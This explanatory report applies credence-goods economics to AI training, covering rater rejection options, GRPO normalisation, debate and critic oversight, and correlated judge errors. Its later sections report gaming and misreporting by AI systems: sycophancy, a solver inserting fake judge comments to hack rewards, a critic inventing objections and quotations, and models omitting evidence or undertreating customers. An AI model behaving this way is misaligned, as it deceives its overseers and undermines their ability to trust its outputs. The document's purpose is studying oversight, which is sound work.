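One result under verifiability concerns the premise that an indifferent expert acts honestly. When the researcher put 300 records of human decisions into Claude's instructions, it charged 4 and 8, a markup of 2 on each treatment. The equal markups attracted customers, as the theory predicts, and 67 per cent took part, about as many as with human experts. But the markups did not protect these customers, because Claude gave all of them the cheap treatment even though this earned it nothing extra.

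In a further experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to Claude, and a large majority did. When experts could also choose Claude's objective, 80 per cent of customers took part in the market without liability or verifiability if they could see the choice, and 66 per cent did if they could not. When Claude always maximised the expert's payoff, telling customers so reduced participation from 70 to 56 per cent, so hiding that objective drew in customers who would have been wiser to stay out.

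*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* used a newer model, GPT-5.1, for both experts and customers. In single rounds without liability or verifiability, customers went only to experts instructed to maximise the two sides' total payoff, and those experts charged so little that they lost money. Under liability, everybody took part.

With verifiable treatments, GPT-5.1 customers did nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Self-interested experts charged 5 and 9 on average, so both markups were 3, but no customer came. Experts without a stated objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. A customer who expects to get that treatment gains 1 on average, less than the 1.6 for staying out, yet all the customers came. They seem to have considered how high the prices were and ignored the incentive that the difference between them gave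 the expert.

The study also ran markets of 16 rounds. The table compares people with GPT-5.1 when customers couldn't recognise experts from one round to the next and neither liability nor verifiability applied:

| | Customers who took part | Average price paid | Big problems undertreated | Customers per active expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 5.4 | 73% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 77% | 4.7 | almost all | 3.0 |
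| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 3.9 | all | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100% | 3.4 | 6% | 3.5 |

The first row shows human participants from the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. GPT-5.1 customers tended to choose the cheapest expert, and whether she cheated depended almost entirely on her instructions.

Letting customers recognise experts did not always help. With self-interested experts, the four customers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. They could have left, or avoided an expert who had cheated them, but they kept coming back for the low prices.

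The figures for total income deserve less confidence. If every customer trades and every expert undertreats, a group should earn 12 per round on average. Self-interested experts and their customers reportedly earned about 15, even though some customers stayed out. Unless the undertreatment figures are wrong, more than the stated half of the problems drawn in the simulation must have been small. This makes total income harder to compare across conditions, though it matters less for prices and participation.

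### Predictions and findings

| Prediction | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Liability brings customers into the market | Holds for people, Claude and GPT-5.1 |
| A liable expert charges one constant price, and customers who may refuse accept it | Fails at ESSEC, where prices depended on the recommendation and customers refused one offer in five |
| Customers refuse expensive recommendations often enough to deter lies | Didn't happen at ESSEC, though the conditions for Fong's result weren't met |
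| Equal markups make experts honest | Fails for Claude |
| Experts lie more to customers who will accept more | Fits the reimbursed passengers, the insured customers and the high-risk customers in the laboratory, but not the dentists' treatment of low-status patients |
| Experts who can't tell customers apart sort them with several price lists | Not tested in these studies |
| Experts specialise when a second visit is cheap | Not tested in these studies |

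Sorting by price list would not be hard to test in a laboratory. Customers would need to know their own h while the expert didn't, and the expert would need to be able to post two lists at once. The theory then predicts that low-risk customers choose the list with honest advice and high-risk customers choose the flat offer. In all the laboratory markets described here, an expert offered each customer at most one pair of prices.

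A test of specialisation would have to let experts set their own prices and let customers leave after hearing a diagnosis and pay d again for another. If experts are liable and customers can't verify the treatment, the outcome should change when d crosses (1 − h)(c2 − c1), which is 2 with the payoffs from the experiments on language models. The constant price should persist when a visit costs 3, and specialists should replace it when a visit costs 1.

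## Can the raters who train AI systems reject an answer?

The language models in those experiments were trained before they entered the market. Developers train such models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and these raters are often in the same position as the driver, because they can't tell exactly what the question needed.

A developer can mark a maths answer or run a program to see if it works. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when they want to know which of two explanations is clearer.

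*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to imitate good example answers. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and raters, who can be people or other language models, choose which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the original model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

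The raters' choices are only judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under time pressure, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### From the garage to the rater

The parts of the economic model correspond to parts of this procedure roughly as follows:

| In the market | In training |
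|---|---|
| Expert | Policy |
| Customer | Rater |
| Diagnosis | Working out what the prompt needs |
| Treatment | The answer |
| Cost of a visit, d | The time and effort of getting and reading another answer |
| Liability | A test that catches answers that fail |
| Verifiability | A reliable record of what the policy did |
| Refusal | Rejecting every answer |
| Commitment | Having to choose one of the answers |
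| Homogeneity | Raters and prompts that are all alike |
| Posted price | Nothing |

The three frauds have counterparts in AI training too. Code that looks finished but fails later is undertreatment. An answer padded with material the user didn't need is overtreatment, and an answer that reports checks the policy never ran is overcharging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a bias towards longer answers among the known weaknesses of reward models. An unneeded cooler costs the mechanic money, but extra length doesn't lower the policy's reward unless the developer adds a penalty for it.

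The biggest gap in the comparison is that the standard result depends on posted prices, and a policy has none. The reward is the nearest thing to a payment, but the rater's judgment determines it after he has seen the answer. So no price list can make the policy indifferent between a right answer and a wrong one, and the proof that commitment is harmless doesn't apply.

Unlike an expert, who works out which repairs customers will refuse and sets her prices accordingly, a policy also doesn't have to plan anything. Training makes answers more likely if they scored well and less likely if they scored badly, which can produce something that looks like fraud without any intention. The economic theory can still help identify which behaviour a reward favours, but training may stop before the policy learns it. And the rater, like someone paid to inspect repairs on other people's cars, usually doesn't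 have to live with the answer.

Others have treated raters as buyers. A 2024 forum post, *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, proposed a training method in which raters are the "buyers" and the model in training is the "informer". *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) develops a formal theory in which a better-informed model supplies information to a rater. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, applies the idea to firms that sell AI services to users who can't judge their reliability. The closest precedent is *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), which studies a rater choosing between two chatbots and assumes that he can't abstain. None of these works seems to connect the treatment of raters as buyers with the commitment assumption in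 the theory of credence goods. That connection and the arithmetic in the examples below are this report's own.

### What a forced comparison leaves out

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If answer a has the score r(a) and answer b has the score r(b), the chance that a rater prefers a is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

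Suppose two answers to one prompt have scores of −1 and −3, and two answers to another prompt have scores of 3 and 1. Now give the rater an outside option, which is to reject everything, and fix its score at 0:

| Scores of the two answers | Prefers the better one if he must choose | Accepts the better one when offered it alone | Rejects both when offered both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −3 | 88% | 27% | 71% |
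| 3 and 1 | 88% | 95% | 4% |

If raters must choose one answer, the two prompts produce the same data. More comparisons between these answers would not reveal that most raters would have rejected both answers to the first prompt.

A rater who must pick an answer is even more constrained than a committed driver at the garage, who can still look at the prices and stay at home.

A tie option doesn't solve the problem, though it does make the comparisons more accurate. The basic Bradley-Terry model has no ties, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if raters see some answers as equal but have to choose anyway, the reward model misjudges how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Suppose raters who may declare a tie prefer answer a 50 per cent of the time and answer b 10 per cent, and declare a tie the other 40 per cent. In a standard extension of Bradley-Terry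 that allows ties, this means a difference in scores of 1.10. If the same raters have to choose and settle ties by tossing a coin, a wins 70 per cent of the time, and the estimated difference falls to 0.85. But even with ties, the data depend only on the difference in scores, so two equally useless answers produce as many ties as two equally good ones.

### Scores within a group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the last step of training. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward from a reward model, a test or a judge. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its original form, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer.

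With four answers, the advantages are:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

For the same four answers, the first three rows give identical updates. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves the general rule that shifting a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the normalised advantage unchanged. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes the match slightly inexact.)

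The third row matters when raters' scores are noisy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which is about recommendation systems, shows that an answer scored slightly above several equal ones gets the same advantage as one complete success among failures. If the small difference is an accident of who happened to respond, training still reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a real success. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores across the whole batch of prompts avoids this. If that were 0.4, the best answer in the first row would have an advantage of about 0.19 instead of 1.5. However, the second row would still have the same advantages as the first.

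*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only two answers per prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only which answer scored higher. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, so GRPO turns even an absolute score into a forced comparison.

The level of the rewards would have no effect on the expected update even if the average were not subtracted. Gao and colleagues recall a classical result that when an answer's reward depends only on that answer, subtracting the average reward of the other answers reduces noise without changing the expected update. A policy has to produce some answer, so its probabilities always add up to 100 per cent and it cannot make every possible answer less likely. This resembles the expert's half of the commitment assumption, under which she has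 to treat everyone she examines.

Some developers reward each answer according to how often it beats the others in its group. The average win rate is then always one-half, however good or bad the answers are.

The last two rows of the table show what happens when a rater rejects everything. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same result for any group of pass-or-fail rewards, whose spread is zero if all the answers fail or all succeed. A rater who rejects all four answers therefore has no effect on the policy, at least through that prompt, whereas a driver who refuses every offer costs the garages their profit.

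### Letting raters say no

Some data sets let raters reject both answers. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, includes the label "Neither response is valid". But Rho and Lee (2025) report in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that the data set's creators used this label only to clean the data, dropping those examples before training the reward model. The reward model therefore did not learn from these rejections.

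Raters can also judge each answer separately. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the policy directly on answers labelled desirable or undesirable. A rejection can therefore make an answer less likely even when there is no better answer to the same prompt to compare it with. The probability it loses goes to other answers, some of which no rater may have seen.

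Developers can also produce such labels from old comparisons by calling the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable, but these labels still come from a forced choice. Rho and Lee object that the data show only that one answer was better than the other. In the example with scores of −1 and −3, most of the answers labelled desirable are ones that raters would reject 73 per cent of the time if they could.

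Rubrics are a third possibility. The rater, or a model acting as a judge, checks each answer against a fixed list of criteria, so a bad answer gets a low score even if the alternatives are worse. The next step may discard that information. If the rewards in the table above came from a rubric, the first two rows would still produce the same update.

Rho and Lee build the outside option into the reward model. Their raters see one or more answers and may reject them all. Rejection has a score of 0, which fixes the level that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often raters choose it to how often they reject everything. A positive score means an answer is good enough for its prompt, and the standard can be stricter for a factual question than for a poem.

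The method depends on keeping the rejections in the data. Suppose raters reject both answers half the time, and a developer who wants a more balanced data set deletes three-quarters of those cases. Every score then rises by about 1.39, according to Rho and Lee's formula. An answer that should score −1, with a 27 per cent chance of acceptance, instead scores 0.39 and appears to have a 60 per cent chance.

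One test of the method used a small language model that completes film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for the raters and accepted positive reviews, with some random noise. The language model wrote a set of completions, and the reward model picked the best. As the set grew from 1 to 32 completions, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable completions that the reward model rated acceptable rose from 104 to 210. Each extra completion is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one.

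Rho and Lee then had the policy write 16 completions and stop if the best one scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more, and the best of the 32 had to score above 0.748. This reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

The drawback seems larger than those averages suggest. The reported precision rose from 88.0 to 94.3 per cent, and combined with the counts, this implies that the stricter rule also passed about a third fewer acceptable completions. The counts also imply about 1,750 accepted completions in the first case, but the article describes a test on 1,000 prompts, so the relative changes are safer to use than the counts.

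The experiment changed which completions reached the reader but did not change the policy. There is little evidence on whether a rejection option changes a trained policy. None of the experiments described here compares two policies trained on the same answers, one with rejections in the data and one without.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers a related but opposite case, in which every answer in a group is correct and the advantages are therefore all zero. It adds artificial answers with a reward of 0. In a group of four correct answers, adding one artificial failure gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.45, and adding four raises this to 0.94. According to the paper, however, a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

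Adding an outside option to every group in the same way would change individual updates but not what the policy learns on average. Suppose the option is worth 0.5 and the method subtracts only the average. With rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the average including the outside option is 0.2, so the three worst answers become less likely and the best one gets no push. With rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the average is 0.84, so all four answers become more likely. But because the outside option is a constant that the policy can't choose, its effects cancel out over many groups, for the same reason that the level of the rewards didn't matter before.

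### Letting the policy decline

The level matters only if the policy has an outside option of its own, such as answering "I don't know". Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one −1 and an honest "I don't know" 0. If the policy gives three answers and declines once, the advantage of declining is 1.5 when raters reject the three answers and −1.5 when they accept them, so the policy learns to decline when its answers are bad.

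Rejection has this effect only because it scores lower than declining. If both score 0, guessing never scores worse than declining, so the policy gains nothing by declining. If an accepted answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a rejected answer scores −c, the policy gains by answering only when the chance of acceptance is above c/(1 + c), which is 50 per cent when c is 1 and 75 per cent when c is 3.

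Raters can reject an answer even in forced comparisons if declining is one of the possible answers. A rater who has to choose between a bad answer and "I don't know" can choose the second. After enough of these choices, the reward model learns to score each kind of answer relative to declining, which serves as the outside option and has a score of 0. Suppose the policy at first gives two answers and "I don't know" equally often. In a common form of RLHF, training multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If the factor is e^score, the policy ends up declining 71 per cent of the time when the answers score −1 and −3, but only 4 per cent of the time when they score 3 and 1.

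So the most important factor is whether raters ever get to compare an answer with no answer. Developers can allow this by adding a separate button for rejecting every answer, as long as the results affect the reward. They can also include honest refusals in the comparisons, though raters who dislike refusals may rate them lower even when the alternative is worse.

### Is forced choice a threat to honesty?

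Hörner and Onuchic's model suggests that a rater who has to choose between two chatbots can still get honest answers. One chatbot has the true answer, a number between −1 and 1, and the other has no information about it. Each gains if the rater chooses it. The rater can't tell which is which, but he knows the truth to within some margin of error, so he can rule out an answer that is too far off. In the equilibrium that is best for the rater, the informed chatbot always tells the truth.

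This works because he favours the more extreme answer when both seem possible. If he tossed a coin instead, the uninformed chatbot would give moderate answers, because these are less likely to fall outside his margin. With a margin of 0.5, both answers seem possible 42 per cent of the time, and he picks the wrong chatbot in half of those cases, so he is wrong about 21 per cent of the time overall.

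Hörner and Onuchic remark in a footnote that the rater could always identify the informed chatbot if he could abstain and commit to a rule beforehand. They don't spell out the rule, but one possibility is to ask both chatbots which of them is informed, and to choose the one they name only if they agree. The uninformed chatbot then gets nothing whether it lies or tells the truth, so the rule needs the familiar assumption that an indifferent expert acts honestly.

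In this model, being able to abstain helps, but it isn't what keeps the informed chatbot truthful. The model also assumes that each chatbot knows which of them is informed, whereas in ordinary RLHF both answers often come from the same policy, which may not know whether either is right.

### Raters who can't tell what was needed

The value of a right to reject depends on the rater's judgment. Suppose again that acceptance earns 1, declining 0 and rejection −1, and that a policy can answer a certain kind of question correctly 65 per cent of the time. Raters reject all the wrong answers, but they also reject 30 per cent of the correct ones, perhaps because those answers contradict something they believe. They accept only 45.5 per cent of all answers, so answering earns less on average than declining, and the policy learns to decline questions that it would usually have got right. In the market,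 customers who refuse repairs they need cause a similar loss, but there the refusals can deter the expert from lying.

Raters can also accept answers they should reject. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how raters who reward answers that agree with their premises can train a reward model to favour agreement. Suppose the user's question contains a mistake that only 40 per cent of raters recognise. When raters choose between an answer that corrects the mistake and one that goes along with it, 60 per cent choose the second. If they judge each answer separately, 40 per cent accept the correction and 60 per cent accept the agreement, so the policy learns to agree under both systems.

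In an early experiment that Dario Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it was grasping the ball. An option to reject would not have helped, because the evaluators thought the hand had succeeded.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a numerical example in which every statement is true. It can be read as a question about whether a food additive is harmful. The rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is. The model knows of a study that would raise this to 40 per cent, and of a failed replication that would bring it back to 20 per cent. A rater who hears only about the study revises his view more, and finds the answer more informative, than one who hears about both. If the reward depends on how useful the answer seems, the model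 does better by leaving out the replication.

In the same example, the right to reject an answer would help little. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use for forecasts, the study alone seems to the rater to be worth 0.31, and the full account 0.04. (Their text compares only the gains if the additive turns out to be harmful, but their general formula gives these values.) Given all the evidence the model has, however, 10 per cent was a better estimate than 40, so moving from 10 to 40 makes the rater's forecast worse by about 0.05. He would have done better to reject the answer and keep his old estimate, but he gladly accepts it because it seems useful to him.

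## Can another AI system serve as a second opinion?

The rater in the food additive example goes wrong because nobody tells him about the failed replication. A second adviser could mention it. In the car repair market, drivers get this help when another visit is cheap and the rival mechanic wants the sale. The theory also assumes that every diagnosis is correct, so two mechanics never make the same honest mistake.

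A rater can easily get another model's view, although he still has to read it. The other two conditions are harder to meet. A second model has no sale to win, but it does what its training rewarded. If its training rewarded agreeing with people, it may be a weak check on a first model that learned the same habit. Even without that habit, models make mistakes, and different models often make the same ones.

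### One adviser or two

Researchers compare two ways of advising a judge, who takes the rater's place and can be a person or a weaker model. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a consultancy.

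Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Each question had two possible answers, and the judges chose the right one this often:

| Help the judge received | People | Model judges |
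|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Consultancy does badly here partly because the experiment required the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also made advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that a judge seemed most likely to accept, which is a rough substitute for training. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The consultant result also partly reflects the design, because a consultant who always won would leave the judge right only half the time.

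The judges in that experiment lacked information, whereas a rater often lacks skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, in which model judges saw everything the advisers saw. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but little or no more accurate than when they answered alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate. The researchers also examined 12 logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11, the judge had reasoned badly, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

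When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

For training, that difference can matter more than the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose 84 per cent of a policy's answers are right, which is how often the consultant chose correctly on the text tasks without hidden information. A judge who accepts 90 per cent of all answers, right or wrong, is correct 77 per cent of the time, but right answers are no more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones. A judge who accepts 80 per cent of right answers and half of wrong ones is correct only 75 per cent of the time, but makes right answers 30 percentage points more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones.

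### Results with stronger models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

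The percentages for debate are consistent with correct answers rising from 38 to 53 among 92 people. That is a clear improvement, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The judges in the earlier experiment, who reached 88 per cent, had confirmed quotations, while these participants had only the debaters' claims. Combining the verdicts of small groups, with more weight for confident members, gave 65.3 per cent accuracy.

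Model judges had less room to improve. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after a debate, the only significant improvement among the eight model judges. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic (the same model in a different role) says whether it agrees. Neither role requires the model to argue for an answer it has judged wrong. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

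In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence made the judge check less. With one pair of models, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so these results can't show which matters more.

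A single critique helped the judge as much as a full debate with rebuttals, so a second opinion adds only one message to read. But using two consultants instead of one did not close the gap on programming tasks. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the second consultant adds advocacy but no independent check.

### A critic that gains by objecting

These experiments tested whether advice helps a judge, but did not use the judge's verdicts to train the advisers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained advisers this way on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. One model learned to play both solver and critic, while a weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the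 critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. For example, it added comments written as if by the judge, and 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. At its best, the solver with a critic got 74.7 per cent of problems right, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answer.

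The 2-point difference at the peak is small, but accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. That result is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

However, the critic did not become an honest adviser, because its reward encouraged false objections. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded anything and objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of a problem. If a solution is correct and all eight verdicts accept it, the critic receives no reward. A false objection that changes one verdict earns it 0.125, and there is no penalty if the objection fails.

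A rival mechanic, unlike the critic, gains by contradicting the first mechanic only if she wins the sale, and then she has to do the repair. If she is liable and tells a driver that his problem is minor, the car must run when she has finished. The critic never has to produce a better solution, so it is restrained only by the judge's ability to recognize bad objections. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, although the solver also became more aggressive.

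Even with the normal judge, the critic won almost every time in early trials by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will fool the judge unless something like this limit prevents it. They also cite a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

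Some cheaper arrangements failed. Reward hacking emerged faster when the judge compared two solutions by the same model than when it saw only one. In preliminary trials, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver helped no more than having no critic. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critic did help, but only because their solver had no chance to adapt to it. The critic therefore has to keep learning as well, which makes training slower and more expensive.

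### When both models are wrong

The solver and the critic in these experiments are copies of one model, but one can catch the other's mistakes because checking a solution is a different task from finding one. The models that Elasky and colleagues used as solvers got 60 to 74 per cent of problems right, but correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of solutions.

Shared mistakes matter more when the second model simply answers the same question again. Suppose two models each get 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 4 of the first one's 20 errors. If instead it repeats 60 per cent of them, both are wrong on 12 questions:

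| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first model wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second model wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Error rate when they agree | 5.9% | 14.3% |

A rater who investigates every disagreement finds that the first model is wrong in half of them, whether or not the models share errors, so shared errors don't make his search look less productive. When the models share errors, he has fewer disagreements to investigate, which he may take as a sign that the models are reliable, but he misses three times as many errors.

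Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of similarity with a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, and the formula subtracts the agreement expected for that reason. In the table, independent models agree on 68 questions and score 0. The models with shared errors agree on 84, so they score (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer.

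The researchers had nine models judge the answers of many others without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher its score tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, since a model that resembles an accurate judge is probably accurate too. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41.

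*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model acting as a judge can be too generous even without favouring related models. It marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

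This 60 per cent is how often the two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The 60 per cent in the example above is the chance that the second model is wrong at all when the first is. The two can be combined for questions with several possible answers. If both models are wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, about 7 errors stay hidden and the other 5 show up as disagreements.

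Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, so a rater gets a better second opinion from a different company's model. The benefit is limited, because more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. If the trend has continued, today's best models give each other worse second opinions than the studied models did.

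Using more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Carro and colleagues had panels of models discuss a debate after reading it. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to accuracy. During the discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason they improved.

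Discussion can even create shared errors. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), models that debate over several rounds see more and more of the same text, and their answers become more alike. A vote among them therefore contains fewer independent opinions than there are voters. A rater should ask for a second opinion before the second model has seen the first one's answer, unless he wants a critique of that answer.

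### Asking a cheap model first

Some AI services send every question to a cheap model first and pass the hard ones to an expensive model. This resembles the specialised garages, where every driver starts with a cheap expert and those with major problems pay for a second diagnosis.

Suppose the costs are the same as in the repair example: a cheap answer costs 20, a costly one costs 100, and reading the question costs each model 5. Half the questions are hard. If the cheap model can recognise a hard question just by reading it, only the reading cost is duplicated, and the average cost is 67.5, as with specialised garages.

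Often, though, the cheap model has to attempt an answer before anyone can tell that the question is too hard for it. The service then pays 25 for every question and another 105 for each one in the hard half, or 77.5 on average. Each hard question is read and answered twice, and the first answer is thrown away. Trying the cheap model first still costs less than sending every question to the costly model, at 105 each, unless more than about 76 per cent of questions are hard.

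A specialised garage has a reason to pass major problems on, since it is liable and would lose money on them. A cheap model has such a reason only if its training rewarded declining more than answering wrongly. Otherwise it will tend to keep questions it should pass on. If it keeps one in five of the hard questions and answers them badly, one answer in ten is inadequate, while the average cost falls from 77.5 to 67. A developer who watches only the bill will therefore think the system has improved.

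The costly model can't correct these answers because it never receives the questions. To find the mistakes, the developer has to send it some of the questions that the cheap model didn't pass on, and pay for both models even when the question is easy. The check still misses any mistake that both models make.

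## What happens when raters and prompts differ?

Developers collect judgments from many people about many kinds of question, and they usually fit one reward model to all of them. That model gives each answer one score, so it treats all raters as if they had the same tastes. This is the homogeneity assumption again, though raters differ from one another as much as drivers do.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units, and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 5. If each rater's less preferred answer is worth 0 to them, A is worth 1.2 on average and B is worth 2.0. A policy that must give everyone the same answer should therefore give B.

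The raters' comparisons point the other way. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters in the first group choose A 88 per cent of the time, while those in the second group almost always choose B. Over all comparisons, A wins with a probability of

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531.

A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A about 0.12 higher than B, so training moves the policy towards A.

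More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would stronger preferences. The second group already chooses B 99.3 per cent of the time, so even if these raters preferred B by 500 units instead of 5, A would still win 52.8 per cent of comparisons. Changes in strength noticeably affect raters' choices only when the preference is weak. If the first group preferred A by just 1 unit, it would choose A 73 per cent of the time, and B would win overall.

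### How one reward model adds up disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity, and also the rater's instructions if some raters are told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits most customers, but poorer pupils may never learn how they could pay for college.

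Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn with equal probability, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

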